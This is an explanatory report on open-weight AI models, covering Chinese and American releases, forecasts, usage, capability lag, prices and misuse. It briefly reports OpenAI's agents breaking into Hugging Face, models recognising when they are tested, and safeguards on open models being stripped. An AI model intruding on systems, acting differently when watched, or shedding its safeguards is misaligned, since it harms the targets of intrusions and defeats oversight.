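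The timing is consistent with DeepSeek influencing Baidu, which needed only to change its plans for a model it was already developing. Baidu might have opened Ernie eventually without DeepSeek, because Ernie had already been losing ground to rivals. Lim (2025) wrote in *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up* that Apple was reportedly considering Alibaba instead of Baidu as its AI partner in China. But Alibaba's open models were already popular in 2024, when Li cited the abundance of such models as a reason not to publish. He changed his estimate of what Baidu would gain after R1 and named DeepSeek as a cause, so DeepSeek's influence on the decision is well supported.

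In April 2025 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, complained that DeepSeek could handle only text and often made things up. On 30 June Baidu released ten versions of Ernie 4.5 under Apache 2.0, the largest with 424 billion parameters.

In the same week of February, Baidu announced that its chatbot would be free from April. This was a separate decision about price, which Baidu could have made while keeping the weights private.

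### The American response to Chinese models

From 2025, some Americans described their work on open models as an answer to China's. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 called for leading American open models and proposed making it easier for start-ups and academics to get computing power, but it left each developer to decide what to publish. The plan cannot have caused the release of gpt-oss 13 days later, because OpenAI had promised that model in March.

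Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, launched the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models, in early August. A month earlier he had called his proposal the American DeepSeek Project. He wanted at least one American laboratory to have 10,000 or more leading chips for building open models. The project was a campaign and trained no models. Its motive is clear, but there is no public evidence that it persuaded a company to release an open model.

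Chinese competition may have encouraged Nvidia to invest more in its open Nemotron models, but it did not start the series. Nvidia published a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model in June 2024, months before DeepSeek became famous, and built later versions on Meta's Llama. In December 2025 it began releasing Nemotron 3 along with much of the training data. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who runs an open model, so it benefits when more are released, whatever country they come from.

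Reflection AI made the clearest American response to DeepSeek's success. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded the Brooklyn start-up in 2024 to build coding agents, but after DeepSeek released R1 it presented itself as the Western counterpart to the Chinese open developers. Its chief executive, Misha Laskin, warned in October 2025 that others would set the world's standards for AI if America did nothing. He had just raised $2 billion from investors including Nvidia, and the argument also suited them. But Reflection changed its business after R1 and spent a year building an open model, so the link to DeepSeek is well supported.

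Reflection announced that model, Beam, on 5 October 2026. It has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. According to Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026), Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, then ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips. By the same rule of thumb as before, training on those tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, roughly as much as DeepSeek-V3's main training. The reinforcement learning took about 7 million chip-hours, two and a half times V3's total, on much faster chips.

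Beam only partly caught up. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 it came within a point of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with 80.1 to that model's 81.0, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 90.6 and Kimi K3 reached 88.3. Reflection emphasised efficiency instead, saying that Beam needs a third to a quarter of GLM-5.2's computing on reasoning tests. Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) explains how it estimated this:

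computing per answer ≈ 2 × parameters used per token × average tokens generated

GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion parameters per token, about 1.7 times as many as Beam. To reach the claimed saving, Beam must also write answers about half as long as GLM-5.2's, which is believable because Reflection trained it to avoid unnecessary length. But the formula leaves out prompt processing and running the servers, and nobody outside the company had checked the scores at launch. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses fewer parameters per output token than Beam and scored higher.

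Reflection promised to release the weights under Apache 2.0, along with its safety results, by the end of October. They were not yet out on 17 October, when Lambert wrote that more than 20 Chinese open models were better than any Western one except Beam and Muse Spark Open.

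## Measured effects of open releases against the forecasts

Most early predictions were about single models, such as GPT-2 or LLaMA. In 2023, when anyone could download models like Llama 2 and Falcon, researchers and officials began to forecast the effects of open release in general. Later measurements make it possible to check some of those forecasts.

### What researchers and officials expected

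In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues accepted that open-source software and AI had so far done more good than harm. They thought the models of 2023 probably weren't capable of causing the most extreme harms. But they predicted that some models likely to appear soon would be too risky to publish, at least at first. They advised developers to assume that the next generation might be able to help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure.

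Seger and colleagues argued that publishing software usually favours defenders, because attackers would find many of the flaws anyway, and a patch normally fixes a flaw completely and installs itself. With a published AI model, by contrast, attackers can remove the safeguards, researchers often can't find the cause of a fault, and users may refuse an update that takes abilities away. They called their conclusion tentative. They also expected advances at the frontier to come almost entirely from large, rich laboratories, so they thought openness would mainly help people find new uses for existing models.

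A few months later, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) examined the evidence for such worries. They wanted every study of misuse to describe the threat, the existing risk and defences, the evidence that open models added to the risk, how easily people could defend against the added risk, and the study's own assumptions. Six of the seven studies they checked, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, were incomplete by this standard, though they stressed that an incomplete study could still be right.

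They also estimated two risks themselves. They thought open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. This assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers even as models improved. They thought the added risk was considerable for fake sexual images of real people, since anyone could fine-tune an image generator on photographs of one person and run it on a laptop.

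President Biden had asked for advice on open weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, collected 332 public comments. It published its report in July 2024, the month Meta published Llama 3.1 405B. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) advised against restrictions for the time being because the evidence neither justified them nor ruled them out for the future. It recommended that the government instead monitor specific risks, set a threshold for each, and act when a model crossed one.

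NTIA expected open models to match the abilities of leading closed ones "within months or years". It called this interval the "policymaking runway", because a restriction works best before an ability appears in published weights. It also hoped that American open models would spread around the world and that developing countries would then use fewer models from rival states.

### Who uses open models

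Vercel's gateway passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Open-weight models' share of the tokens on this gateway rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). On OpenRouter, a similar service, eight of the ten busiest models that August had open weights, and Mozilla counted seven of the eight as Chinese. On 3 August DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests, ending Google's 51 weeks in first place.

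These services attract developers who shop around. Their figures leave out ChatGPT subscriptions, contracts made directly with a developer, and copies that companies run on their own machines. Token counts also overstate open models' share of spending. If open models handled 56% of tokens at 30% of the closed price, they would account for only about 28% of spending.

Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed about 1,400 developers in 2026. 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, so at least half used both. But projects with open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than those with closed models. Mozilla campaigns for open software, which makes this unfavorable result more believable. Developers most often complained about infrastructure costs (27%) and about security, privacy or compliance (26%), while only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

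NTIA's hope for American models has failed so far, because the models that free weights helped spread around the world were China's. In mid-2024, NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models made elsewhere. By October 2025, developers were building far more new derivatives on Alibaba's Qwen than on Meta's Llama. The traffic rankings are sorted by model, not by the customer's country, so they can't show which models developing countries use, the part of the forecast NTIA cared about most.

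Kapoor and colleagues expected open models to increase competition among companies that build products on them, but not among chip suppliers. The forecast about chip suppliers has held up. In September 2026 Nvidia, the leading chip supplier, paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face, the site from which most people download open weights.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Researchers measure the lag between open and closed models by taking an open model's score and finding how long ago a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, used outside data. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, used the institute's own hacking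 tests. Mozilla used METR's estimates of the longest task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time.

| Measured by | Date | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Capabilities Index | 3 months |
| AISI | December 2025 | Outside data | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Capabilities Index, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Judging photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
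| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |

*The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that Epoch AI's estimate of the gap grew slightly between its two measurements, while AISI found that the gap in hacking, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had narrowed. Both findings can be right, since developers may have concentrated on programming and security at the expense of other skills.

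Comparisons between one open model and one closed model are noisy. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 three days after K2.6. But Epoch AI's margin of error for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, a range wider than the average 8-point gap between open and closed models.

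Mozilla turned its lag into a difference in task length:

closed task length ÷ open task length = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times (2^0.8) as long as the best open model can. When the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open one can handle a task of about 7 hours.

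These figures may also be too small. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. The public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two. However, private testers often use outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a host that runs an open model badly would make the gap look larger than it is. AISI's own hacking tests showed a longer lag than Epoch AI's index, which fits the analysis, though open models may just be weaker at hacking.

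NTIA correctly forecast that open models would catch up within months or years, and months turned out to be the better guess. If the lag AISI measured still holds, open models should have matched the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, between August and November. Kimi K3 had not matched it in late July, when AISI found it far behind the frontier, but that test came too early to settle the question. A later one would show whether the lag is still four months or longer.

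The prediction that large laboratories would keep the lead has also held up. On AISI's hacking tests, the most capable model has always been a closed one, and the strongest open models came from well-funded companies, not volunteers. But developers can now come close to the leading models with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, about an eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5, which it calls speculative. K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the index less than six months later.

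### Prices

Mozilla calculated that the price of the cheapest GPT-4-class model fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. On 1 September 2026, the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index, at 60% of the price. The gap changes with each release, and by mid-October the updated DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was much further behind Claude Opus 5.5 on a revised version of the index.

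NTIA and Kapoor and colleagues both expected open weights to strengthen competition, and falling prices are consistent with that. Nobody has shown how much open models contributed to the fall. Chips and software improved over the same period, and in China's 2024 price war, companies matched a closed rival's prices as quickly as an open rival's. A useful test would compare prices between tasks that open models do well and tasks they do badly.

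### Harm, and why it is hard to count

Seger and colleagues' main forecast looks largely correct about what models would be able to do. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would help someone make a biological weapon, and an open-weight model did better than Muse Spark in the company's biological tests. These were written tests, so they do not show that a novice would succeed in a laboratory.

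It is still unknown whether publishing such models does more harm than good. Nobody has publicly traced a disaster of the kind the paper described to an open model, but that is weak evidence of safety because the forecast concerned rare events. If ten releases each independently carried a 2% chance of contributing to a disaster, the chance of seeing none would still be 82%.

Better evidence would come from experiments that compare what people can do with an open model whose refusals have been removed to what they can do with existing tools. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss did part of this. Tse and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools, so the complaint Kapoor and colleagues made in 2024 remains fair. Testing has also become harder because frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

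The estimate that open models add little risk in finding software flaws was reasonable in 2024, but its assumptions now look doubtful. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to keep defenders ahead by giving their strongest hacking models to vetted users first. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI warned that the narrowing gap between open and frontier models leaves defenders less time to prepare, since open models are cheap to run and their safeguards are easy to bypass. To judge the estimate, researchers would need to know how many attacks used an open model and would have failed without one.

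The warning about sexual images proved correct, and people were already making them when Kapoor and colleagues wrote their paper. NTIA found that open models had made it cheap to create abusive images of real people, including children. Somebody also used a closed model to make the fake images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024. Nobody knows what share of all such images came from open models.

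Misuse is hard to count because of where people run the models. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish personal machines, rented general-purpose computers, and companies that host particular models. Only the hosting companies know which model a customer is using, and they cannot see what happens on the other machines. Text and code carry no reliable mark of the model that wrote them. NTIA cited a case in which Llama 2 may have helped attackers download employees' login details, but could not confirm that it did.

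Developers' threat reports don't fill the gap, because each company can report only on customers it can see. NTIA noted that the state-backed hackers OpenAI disrupted had chosen a closed model even though open ones were available. That counts against the idea that serious attackers always prefer open weights, but hackers who ran a downloaded model would not have appeared in OpenAI's records.

### Hugging Face's defence

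When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model for its investigation because closed models restricted such work. Investigators ask a model to explain malicious code or reconstruct how an intruder moved through a network, and attackers may ask much the same things. Kapoor and colleagues had pointed out in 2024 that looking for flaws with a closed model isn't necessarily misuse, which leaves the provider to guess who is asking. Strict filters will turn away some victims.

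An open model gave Hugging Face a tool that no provider could switch off during an attack. It also let the company keep evidence of the breach on its own machines, a benefit NTIA had listed for security work. This supports the view that open weights help defenders, though Seger and colleagues doubted that this would hold for highly capable models.

The Hugging Face incident is only one case, and the company has far more expertise with open models than most companies that suffer a break-in. Closed developers have also begun to offer their security models to vetted defenders, which helps organisations that applied before they needed access. An intruder could use the same open model as Hugging Face just as freely, and would have no reason to tell anyone.
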